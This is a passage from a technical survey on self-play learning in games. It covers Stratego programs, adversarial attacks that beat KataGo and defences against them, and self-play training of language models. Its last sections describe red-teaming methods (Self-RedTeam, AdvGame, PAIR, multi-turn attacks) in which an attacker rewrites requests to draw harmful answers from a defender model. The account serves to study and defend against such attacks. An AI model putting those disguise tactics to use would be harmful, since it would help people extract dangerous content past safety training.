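### DeepNash

In 2022, Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind presented DeepNash in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. DeepNash learned by self-play and did almost no search during a game. To stop its policies from cycling, the researchers used regularised Nash dynamics, which changes the rewards so that a player is penalised for moving away from a reference policy and receives a matching bonus when the opponent does so. The modified game is still zero-sum, but learning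 in it settles at an equilibrium. That equilibrium becomes the new reference policy, and the process repeats. In theory, the successive reference policies approach a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon. It reached the site's top three, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026). Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, think this result is little evidence of how DeepNash compares with the strongest humans. Most serious players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly.

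One of DeepNash's developers told Sokota and colleagues, from memory, that the training used 1,024 nodes of Google's specialised processors for two to three months. They estimate that this would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

### A damped update

Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, also uses a reference policy, but keeps it fixed and gradually reduces its influence. In any position, let q(a) be the expected payoff of action a, π_old the current policy and ρ the reference policy. The new policy π maximises

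Σ π(a) q(a) − τ · KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_old)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two policies. The regularisation strength τ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The step size η sets how far one update may move from the current policy. The solution is

π_new(a) ∝ [π_old(a) · ρ(a)^(ητ) · e^(η q(a))]^(1/(1 + ητ))

where ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. If τ is 0, this is the multiplicative-weights rule that spiralled away from equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors.

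Suppose a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 against a copy of itself. With a step size of 1 and no regularisation, ten updates change the probabilities to 0.40, 0.03 and 0.56, and exploitability rises from 0.3 to 0.53. With τ = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy, ten updates change them to 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34, and exploitability falls to 0.014. The most common move still cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, but its lead is smaller each time.

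When the policy is close to equal thirds, each update multiplies its distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²/3)/(1 + ητ). If this factor is above 1, the policy spirals outward.

| Regularisation τ | Step size η | Change in distance per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | × 1.155 |
| 0.5 | 1 | × 0.770 |
| 0.1 | 1 | × 1.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | × 0.987 |

The step size that worked with τ = 0.5 is too large with τ = 0.1. When τ is small, the policy converges only if the step size η is below about 6τ, so halving the regularisation roughly halves the largest step size that still converges.

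### Quantal response equilibria

In rock-paper-scissors, the regularisation could stay strong for ever, because the reference policy happens to be the equilibrium. In most games it is not, and a fixed penalty pulls the policy away from the best play. The update stops changing the policy when

π(a) ∝ ρ(a) · e^(q(a)/τ)

If ρ gives every action the same probability and both players' policies satisfy this condition, the policies form a quantal response equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995 to describe people who choose better actions more often, but not always the best one. When τ is very large, the players choose almost at random. As τ approaches 0, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

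The unequal matching pennies game from the previous section shows the size of the error. The first player should choose heads with probability 0.667, but with τ = 0.5 the update settles at 0.534, and a best-responding opponent gains 0.13 beyond the value of the game. That gain falls to 0.026 with τ = 0.1 and to 0.002 with τ = 0.01.

The update rule is called magnetic mirror descent because the reference policy attracts the current one like a magnet. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023). They proved that the current policy itself converges to the regularised equilibrium if the step size is small enough relative to the strength of the regularisation. Counterfactual regret minimisation guarantees this only for the average of all policies so far, which is awkward to store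 when each policy is a neural network.

Using a small τ from the start would avoid most of the error but make learning very slow. In rock-paper-scissors with τ = 0.1, halving the distance from equilibrium takes about 47 updates even with the best step size. With τ = 0.5, it takes two or three. Training is therefore faster when it starts with strong regularisation and large steps and reduces both as the policy improves.

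### Training Ataraxos

Ataraxos has one neural network for arranging the pieces and another for moving them. The setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, basing each choice on the pieces already placed. The move network assigns a probability to every legal move and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Both networks start from random play and learn from the same self-play games. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned setups with random ones, the program became much weaker. Random setups are poor, and training on them also skews the move network's predictions of its opponents' pieces.

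The move network learns by policy gradients, with the two penalties from the update above. Its reference policy picks a random movable piece, then a random legal move for that piece. The setup network receives a bonus for varied setups instead. Over about 42,000 rounds of training, the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference policy falls from 0.05 to 0.002, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the network, falls from 0.0001 to 0.000005.

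When Sokota and colleagues weakened the regularisation too slowly, the program's play remained underdeveloped. The program improved rapidly at first if they weakened it too quickly, but then its play lost variety and it stopped learning, and it was often easy to exploit.

Ataraxos also trains only on moves that turned out much better or much worse than the network predicted. This leaves at most a quarter of the moves, so each round takes about 40 per cent as long as training on all of them. The program also learned more from each game, which Sokota and colleagues could not fully explain.

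### Guessing the hidden pieces

Sokota and colleagues then trained a third network, the belief network, to predict the opponent's hidden pieces in self-play games. It predicts the pieces one at a time, each based partly on the earlier predictions, so repeated sampling produces many complete and plausible arrangements. Ataraxos can therefore search without listing every possible arrangement.

Before each move, Ataraxos samples some arrangements and tries every legal move in each. It plays out 1,000 continuations in total, with the move network choosing moves for both sides, and stops each after 40 moves. It then averages the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value for each candidate move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

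Ataraxos then puts these values into the update formula, with the trained policy as π_old, and samples its move from the resulting probabilities. The search is one more training step, applied to a single position. The step can be much larger than in training because it does not affect the policy in other positions and the values are more accurate. If the network gives two moves the same probability and the search's value for one is 0.022 higher, the update makes that move 2.7 times as likely as the other.

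The belief network samples arrangements as if the opponent played like Ataraxos. A human opponent may play differently, so the samples can be misleading. The penalty for moving away from the trained policy limits how much they can change Ataraxos's play. In the unequal matching pennies game, where an unrestricted search could choose heads every time, the update with Ataraxos's settings would lower the probability of heads only from 0.667 to 0.653.

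Tests confirmed that the search needs this penalty. On the Elo scale, also used to rate chess players, the move network alone scored 2,095 and the full search 2,218. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for leaving the trained policy, the score fell to 1,733, far below the network alone. Without the penalty, the search found moves that worked against the network's own play but not against other opponents.

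### Matches against people

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and more Dutch titles than anyone else. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. If the 16 games that weren't drawn had been independent and each side had been equally likely to win them, the probability of Ataraxos winning at least 15 would have been about 0.00026.

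The games were not independent, because Niemeijer could adapt. He knew that Ataraxos would play the same policy throughout, and he had time to prepare between games. He received a $1,000 fee, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Another former world champion, Vincent de Boer, considered this arrangement a large handicap for the program. The result is stronger evidence than 20 games against an opponent who could not study the program.

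Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Players said its pieces were unusually hard to identify from their movements, and that it sometimes tried bluffs that people consider too risky. It also accepted early draws more readily when attacking looked unfavorable.

The final training run used 16 Nvidia H100 processors for a week, and the belief network needed four more days on 4 of them. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at under $8,000, hundreds of times less than their estimate for DeepNash. That figure excludes the experiments that led to the successful run. Much of the saving came from a fast simulator, which ran about 10 million moves per second on one processor. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer worked.

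The same method, with different settings, trained programs for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and for Barrage Stratego, which gives each player only eight pieces. For Barrage, the learning rate was constant and the regularisation fell for about the first 560 rounds, then stayed constant, so the balance between them was fixed for most of the training.

### Less regularisation, or more search

A simpler method was enough for Generals.io, an online war game in which two players move at the same time and see only the area around their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent against its current self, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. They used proximal policy optimisation, a common policy-gradient method that limits how much an update can gain from changing an action's probability.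 A bonus for randomness discouraged the agent from settling on one narrow strategy. This bonus has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from a policy that chooses every action equally often. They used no separate penalty for moving away from the agent's previous policy, and found that training was stable without one.

Training had to begin with easier games because an untrained agent, which moves at random, almost never finds the enemy base on a full-sized map. The bases started a few squares apart and were moved further away as the agent improved. After seven days of training on four processors, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. It is clearly stronger than both, although the player who did better against it still won more than a third of their games.

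Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's program for Fog of War chess, relies on search instead. It keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and samples a few hundred of them before each move. It builds a game tree from these positions, leaving out any that both players know to be impossible, if both also know that the other knows this. It then uses a form of counterfactual regret minimisation to look for an equilibrium of the reduced game. It judges positions at the edge of the tree with Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess.

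Leaving out positions makes the search possible but loses the guarantees of the poker methods, because some omitted positions may affect the correct choice. Obscuro still won 97 games and lost 3 against players of varying strength, and beat the top-ranked player 16 games to 4. It could not play Stratego in its current form, because the list of possible arrangements would be far too long and there is no program like Stockfish to evaluate positions.

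One of Obscuro's most useful features is a limit on randomness: it chooses among at most three moves, and often plays the one that looks best. In a match of 1,000 games, it scored 70 per cent against a version without this limit. But that version did not adapt to Obscuro's habits. An opponent that did might exploit its greater predictability, so a change that raises the win rate can also raise exploitability.

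### How exploitable is Ataraxos?

Niemeijer, a leading expert, won only one of 20 games against Ataraxos in three weeks. Exploitability, however, depends on how much the best possible opponent could win, and that opponent may play nothing like a human expert. Poker programs, for example, had done well in competitions before Lisý and Bowling showed how much a simple search could win from them.

Sokota and colleagues did not test Ataraxos against a trained best response. The closest evidence comes from 22 versions of its networks saved during training, which they paired for at least 2,000 games each. Later versions generally beat earlier ones. This is encouraging, because if training had cycled through the same strategies, some later versions should have lost badly to older ones. But all the versions came from one training run and may share weaknesses that none of them learned to exploit.

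Results from smaller games make it more plausible that Ataraxos is close to equilibrium. Straka and colleagues cite a large study by Rudolph and colleagues, who measured exploitability in standard test games. Carefully tuned policy gradients with simple regularisation did at least as well as PSRO, neural fictitious self-play and counterfactual regret minimisation. This evidence is indirect, because a method that works in a small game can fail in a larger one, as Deep CFR did when it was applied to Leduc poker after Kuhn poker.

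Training an attacker against the full program would take a lot of computation. Ataraxos spends about 1.26 seconds on each move, and its self-play games last nearly 1,300 moves on average, so a million games would keep one processor busy for about 25 years. Training against the move network without search would be much easier, because the network needs only about 0.004 seconds per move, and far less when many games run at once. Its own training covered 163 million games in a week. An attack on the network should therefore be feasible, although search might protect the full program from some of the weaknesses the attack found.

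## Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Researchers trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It beat KataGo in almost every game, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker. Sokota and colleagues, whose work came later, did not train an attacker against Ataraxos.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The game is zero-sum and both players see the whole board, so in principle a player could work backwards from finished games to the best move in every position. An unexploitable policy therefore exists, and it doesn't need to randomise. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for any computer to work through.

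### How strong KataGo is

David Wu released KataGo in 2019. It learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does. Its network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. Before moving, the program searches ahead by adding positions one at a time to a tree of possible continuations. Each addition is called a visit. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favored and the winner of the game. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, and 64 visits per move are enough to make it superhuman.

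Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, but he started each game with a two-stone handicap, which Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts at roughly 18 points. Shin had studied the program for months and won by playing good Go. In the second game, for example, he followed an opening sequence of more than 50 moves without an error and later cut a large central group in two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that he was still not confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

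### Training an opponent to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a network, which they call the adversary, from scratch on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which they call the victim. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. A policy that makes a particular opponent play badly is called an adversarial policy.

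The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It used these queries to search ahead. A self-play program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. The adversary instead drew the replies from KataGo's network. It modeled KataGo as playing without search, because simulating the search as well would have multiplied the computation by the number of visits.

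A random player almost never beats KataGo, so the adversary began training against early versions from KataGo's published history. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version. Once it could beat the latest version, Wang and colleagues gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first adversary trained this way exploited the end of the game. Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules that computers use, KataGo earns nothing for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed too early, and the adversary then passed and won. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. KataGo had trained under these rules, though the exploit may look like a technicality because two human players would have agreed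 to remove the stray stones. After Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code to prevent early passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program. Training the new adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100 processor, which they estimated at 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat any human, the adversary won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched version and 97.3 per cent against the original.

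The adversary's win rate fell only slowly as KataGo searched more. It still won 82 per cent of games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72 per cent at ten million, where each move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate at ten million visits could be from about 58 to 84 per cent.

These win rates put a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an adversary that wins 97.3 per cent of games averages 0.946. The value of Go, averaged over both colours, is 0, so if the adversary played each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least about 0.95. The maximum is 1, which is the exploitability of always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors.

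### The ring

The second adversary wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones. It places a few stones and lets KataGo surround them with a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which is almost out of empty points. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring in one move, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

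An amateur would see the danger, and amateurs also beat the adversary, which plays poorly against anyone but KataGo. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues note that earlier researchers had argued that such cycles become rare among highly skilled players of games like Go.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, which would normally make a professional almost certain to beat any opponent. By comparison, Shin, the world's best player, needed two extra stones when he played normally against a later version of KataGo in 2026.

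Other people have since used the ring to beat several top programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt. The adversary itself did less well, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so its predictions were often wrong against these programs. Even these few wins are surprising, because the adversary loses to amateurs.

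### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022, after an early version of the research appeared. They started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way, and later added more positions and raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, KataGo needed only 32 visits per move to win all 50 test games against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, still using rings.

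*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on later versions and tests two other defences. The table shows how often the ring attacks won and how much computation was used to train each attacker compared with its victim. An attacker that used as much computation as its victim could train a similar program and win half the games, so a high win rate is most informative when the attacker used much less.

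| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's training, relative to victim's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| June 2022, undefended | 10,000,000 | 10% | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
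| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |

The share for the original attack is 10 per cent here because Tseng and colleagues made a higher estimate of KataGo's training.

The December 2023 version had another weakness. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position. A new adversary set up positions where KataGo gave away two stones as if it could capture one back, but this rule made the recapture illegal. The mistake brought one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. This "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more. In February 2024 the developers added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. Another adversary still beat the May 2024 version with a larger, oblong ring.

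For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, then trained KataGo against that adversary, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits against each adversary it trained on, but the next adversary usually found another way to exploit a ring. These variants look much alike to humans and are equally easy for them to stop. The defence also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, since the original 2022 network won 66 per cent of its games against the final version.

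Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits with only 5 per cent of the victim's computation, but just 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. The defence had therefore made KataGo much harder for a new attacker to beat when KataGo searched deeply.

The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits per move. After further training against this program, the original adversary won 78 per cent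 of games at 65,536 visits. That extra training took about 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for the victim, a much larger share than the other attacks needed. But the result shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Tseng and colleagues test another design, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers, against the ring adversary. They report that it handled ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable.

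### Why self-play missed the weakness

Convolutional networks have been ruled out as the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation. In self-play, copies of the same network play each other, so both sides make the same misjudgements. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the copy that owns the ring does not defend it and the other copy does not attack it. The game ends without a capture, so the result does not reveal the error.

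Rings are also rare in normal games. If they decide one self-play game in 100,000 and KataGo misplays every ring, correcting the mistake would change only one result in 100,000, which is hardly noticeable in training. But an adversary that can create a ring in every game could win nearly all of them. Average strength and worst-case strength can therefore be almost unrelated, even in a game where a perfect policy would be strong by both measures.

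Self-play's theoretical guarantee assumes that each player finds a true best response to the other, even one that looks foolish. KataGo's training searches for improvements much less widely, trying moves that its network already rates highly and evaluating most of the resulting positions with the same network. Extra visits help only if the search reaches the capture, and the adversary may delay this with distractions. Notes on one game in *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, suggest that the adversary leaves a long series of moves elsewhere that each gain a point, which may draw KataGo's search away from the ring.

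Policy-space response oracles, which train best responses and add them to a growing collection of policies, address this problem more directly. Both research teams suggest trying them on Go, along with the method behind DeepNash. The nine-round defence was similar, and its main difficulty was that training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. A collection of policies protects only against weaknesses that one of its best responses has found.

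### How much the attacks prove

The adversary could query KataGo's network without limit, and KataGo never changed in response. An opponent would often lack these advantages. A program that kept learning during the attack, or whose owner limited queries, would be harder to beat. Secrecy offers only limited protection, because people could learn the method from published games and use it on programs they had no access to, such as FineArt, which is not open source.

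Raising the adversary's win rate also took more computation against the defended networks than against the original. Wang and colleagues think that much more such training might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit, but the later results give this idea only limited support. At 65,536 visits, the attacker's win rate rose from 27 per cent against the December 2023 network to 56 per cent against the May 2024 one, despite the additional training. Each figure depends on how good an attacker the researchers happened to find, so the rise does not show that KataGo became more exploitable.

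Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable. At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues also found such a weakness in a strong program. They trained an attacker against a private copy of AlphaZero, and it won 65 per cent of Go games when AlphaZero used 800 visits per move.

Defenders need many different attacks to train against, so finding weaknesses with less compute would help them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which searches for varied game situations in which a policy performs badly, without training an attacker. MADRID could find more kinds of mistake with the same compute, but a situation matters in a real game only if an opponent can bring it about.

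In 2026 KataGo's developers released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says these networks play significantly better for the same amount of search and misread fewer complicated fights. But the earlier transformer program also lost to rings, and gains in average strength don't show that the new networks have overcome this weakness. Showing that would require training new adversaries against them.

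## Language models trained by playing against themselves

KataGo learned only Go, but researchers have also applied self-play to language models, which people use for many tasks besides the game they train on. Some researchers train a model on simple games and test whether it gets better at mathematics. Others make safety training a contest in which an attacker tries to draw harmful answers from a defender.

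### SPIRAL

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three two-player text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, in which the players trade resources that each values differently. The only reward comes at the end of a game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A trade can benefit both negotiators, but this scoring makes the negotiation game zero-sum.

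One model plays both sides, and its instructions specify which side it is playing. On each turn it reads the position, writes out its reasoning and states a move. The policy-gradient update then applies to everything the model wrote, so winning makes both the reasoning and the moves more likely. A habit of working through cases might also help in algebra, unlike the tic-tac-toe moves themselves. The training is online, meaning each batch of games comes from the current model, so the opponent improves along with the learner.

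The update subtracts a baseline from each result to reduce noise. In a zero-sum game, a single average over both seats is useless as a baseline because it is always 0. Suppose the first player wins 80 per cent of games and loses the rest, so its average result is 0.6 and the second player's is −0.6. With a baseline of 0, the update mostly reinforces what the first player wrote and discourages what the second player wrote, however well either played. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average for each seat in each game. A win then counts as 0.4 for the first player and 1.6 for the second, and the average squared size of the learning signal falls from 1 to 0.64.

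Without the separate baselines, the model stopped reasoning, probably because of the extra noise. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35 to 12 per cent about 150 steps into the 400-step training run.

### What the controls show

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks: six of mathematics problems, one of graduate-level science questions and one covering many academic subjects. They report gains of "up to 10%", meaning percentage points, on four models, and their results also include a fifth. As a control, they trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

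| Average score on eight benchmarks (%) | Before | After imitation | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on average for every model, but only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, made large gains. The two models that had already been tuned gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to reason in an orderly way and answer in the expected form, which other kinds of training also teach.

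The game results support this reading. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, the base model won an average of 18.7 per cent of matches across six games, and the SPIRAL version won 59.5 per cent. An instruction-tuned model with no game training won 57.6 per cent. In a simple dice game, the base model won 0.2 per cent of matches and the instruction-tuned model won 97.6 per cent, a gap too wide to come from strategy alone.

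Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4 per cent, almost as high as training on all three games did. Kuhn poker is too small to teach much strategy, so the model was probably practising something more general. To find out what, Liu, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions. These habits grew more common as the mathematics scores rose, though that doesn't prove they caused the rise.

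In another control, the model played against a fixed opponent instead of itself. Training against a random opponent produced no improvement. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning improved less than in self-play. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit this one opponent. The higher win rate alone doesn't establish this, because a model that was getting better at the game in general would also win more often. The smaller gain in reasoning is better evidence that a changing opponent helps.

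### Limits of transfer

A reward for winning does not distinguish between useful reasoning and a trick that works only in one game. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply SPIRAL's learning signal by a score from 0 to 1 for how general the reasoning is, then add a smaller reward or penalty for whether it develops from turn to turn. They had GPT-4 score the reasoning in a sample of the games and gave the remaining games the average score. Multiplying by the generality score also shrinks penalties. If a model loses a game through reasoning that applies only to that game, the multiplied part of the signal is close to 0, and the mistake goes largely uncorrected.

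When Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B-Base, the trained model scored 45 per cent on AMC-23, a set of competition maths problems, compared with 50 per cent for the base model and 60 per cent for their own method. These figures are consistent with one attempt at each of 40 problems, in which case SPIRAL solved two fewer problems than the base model. Liu, Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts per problem and found that SPIRAL raised the score from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent. The rerun is therefore weak evidence that SPIRAL fails to transfer, and the new method's advantage on this test is also only a few problems.

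Five human experts also rated the reasoning in 50 games from 1 to 5 for how abstract it was. The base model averaged 2.48, SPIRAL 3.24 and Stratagem 4.06. Rewarding only wins, as SPIRAL does, had therefore already made the reasoning somewhat more abstract.

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger test of whether models learn something from games that they don't learn from ordinary reasoning problems. They used a language model to write 26 new zero-sum games, then expanded these and SPIRAL's three games into 336 variants. Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its written reasoning and moves, a process called distillation. For comparison, other copies of the smaller models learned from the same amount of text, taken from Qwen3-32B's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems.

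Qwen3-4B-Base's average score over 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5 per cent to 60.6 after training on SPIRAL's games, 60.8 after the ordinary problems and 62.5 after the new games. SPIRAL's games therefore helped no more than the ordinary problems did. However, a computer can score the games without the known answers that the ordinary problems needed. When the researchers kept the new games but removed the teacher's reasoning, the model scored 28.8 per cent, below its starting score, so the moves alone did not help it on these tests. Ordinary problems helped Mistral-Nemo, an instruction-tuned model, far more than either set of games. They raised its score from 43.1 to 53.7 per cent, compared with 47.9 for the new games and 42.7 for SPIRAL's.

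Self-play after distillation added only 0.3 to 2.8 points across four models. Even these gains required a new baseline, because a model plays each of the many game variants only a few times during training. SPIRAL's baseline is a running average that moves 5 per cent of the way towards each new result, so after five games it has covered less than a quarter of the distance to the true average. Li and colleagues instead combine the other results for the same game in the current batch with a prediction based on the game's rules and size. On Qwen3-4B-Base, self-play reached 64.9 per cent with this baseline and 62.7 per cent with SPIRAL's.

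Most of the improvement therefore came from training on a stronger model's reasoning, and competition added little. SPIRAL's gains show that competition can help more when there is no teacher model. Distillation from the new games also helped some skills more than others, raising Qwen3-4B-Base by 28.5 points on logic puzzles but by only 6.7 on tests of knowledge, which playing games does not provide.

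### An attacker and a defender in one model

Developers often make language models safer by finding attacks that work, training the model to resist them and repeating the process. KataGo's defenders did much the same, and new attackers kept beating the system. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead train the attacker and the defender at the same time. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model for both roles.

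The attacker's task is to rewrite a request, without changing its purpose, so that a harmful one looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious. The defender responds to the rewritten request. A separate judge model then classifies whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender scores points for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

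The theoretical claim concerns a simpler game, in which the judge scores each exchange from −1 to 1 and a plain refusal always scores 0. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt scores at least 0, which counts as safe. The defender can guarantee a score of 0 by refusing everything, so its equilibrium payoff is at least 0. If any prompt gave the defender less than that payoff, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the two would not be in equilibrium.

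Like the guarantee in two-player poker, this guarantee holds only if training reaches the equilibrium. It also assumes that the attacker can choose any prompt, but the actual attacker rewrites requests from a fixed collection. "Safe" means safe according to the judge, so a harmful answer that the judge mistakes for a safe one still satisfies the guarantee. If the defender's answers to a prompt vary, and the attacker does not use that prompt at equilibrium, the argument limits only the average score of those answers. For example, a defender that scores 0.5 on nine answers out of ten and −1 on a harmful tenth answer still averages 0.35.

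The training also differs from the game in the theorem. The defender earns less for a refusal if the request was harmless, and both roles receive extra rewards that do not reduce the other's reward, such as one for using the required format.

Self-RedTeam made models safer without reaching this ideal. On disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection, the rate of harmful answers fell from 74.2 to 37.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B and from 67.5 to 21.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 95 per cent, matches a result on undisguised requests, where Llama's rate fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent. Both models still answered nearly all harmless requests that look suspicious, though Qwen's rate of answering fell from 99.2 to 96.9 per cent and Llama's from 98.4 to 93.6 per cent.

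Attacks that adapt to the model were harder to stop. PAIR, an automated method that keeps revising a single prompt, still succeeded against the trained Qwen2.5-14B 10.8 per cent of the time, down from 21.8. An attack spread over several turns succeeded 66 per cent of the time, down from 76. The training game has only one turn, so even a perfect equilibrium would not guarantee protection against that attack.

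Training against a changing attacker reduced harmful answers. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained only on fixed attacks gave harmful answers to 50.5 per cent of the WildJailbreak requests, compared with 37.2 per cent for the version trained by self-play. Training against a changing defender also made the attacker's tactics more varied. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent.

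### Changing the attacker's payoffs

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that safety training should not be zero-sum. If the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, it can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish. Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. The table shows simplified payoffs for a harmful request.

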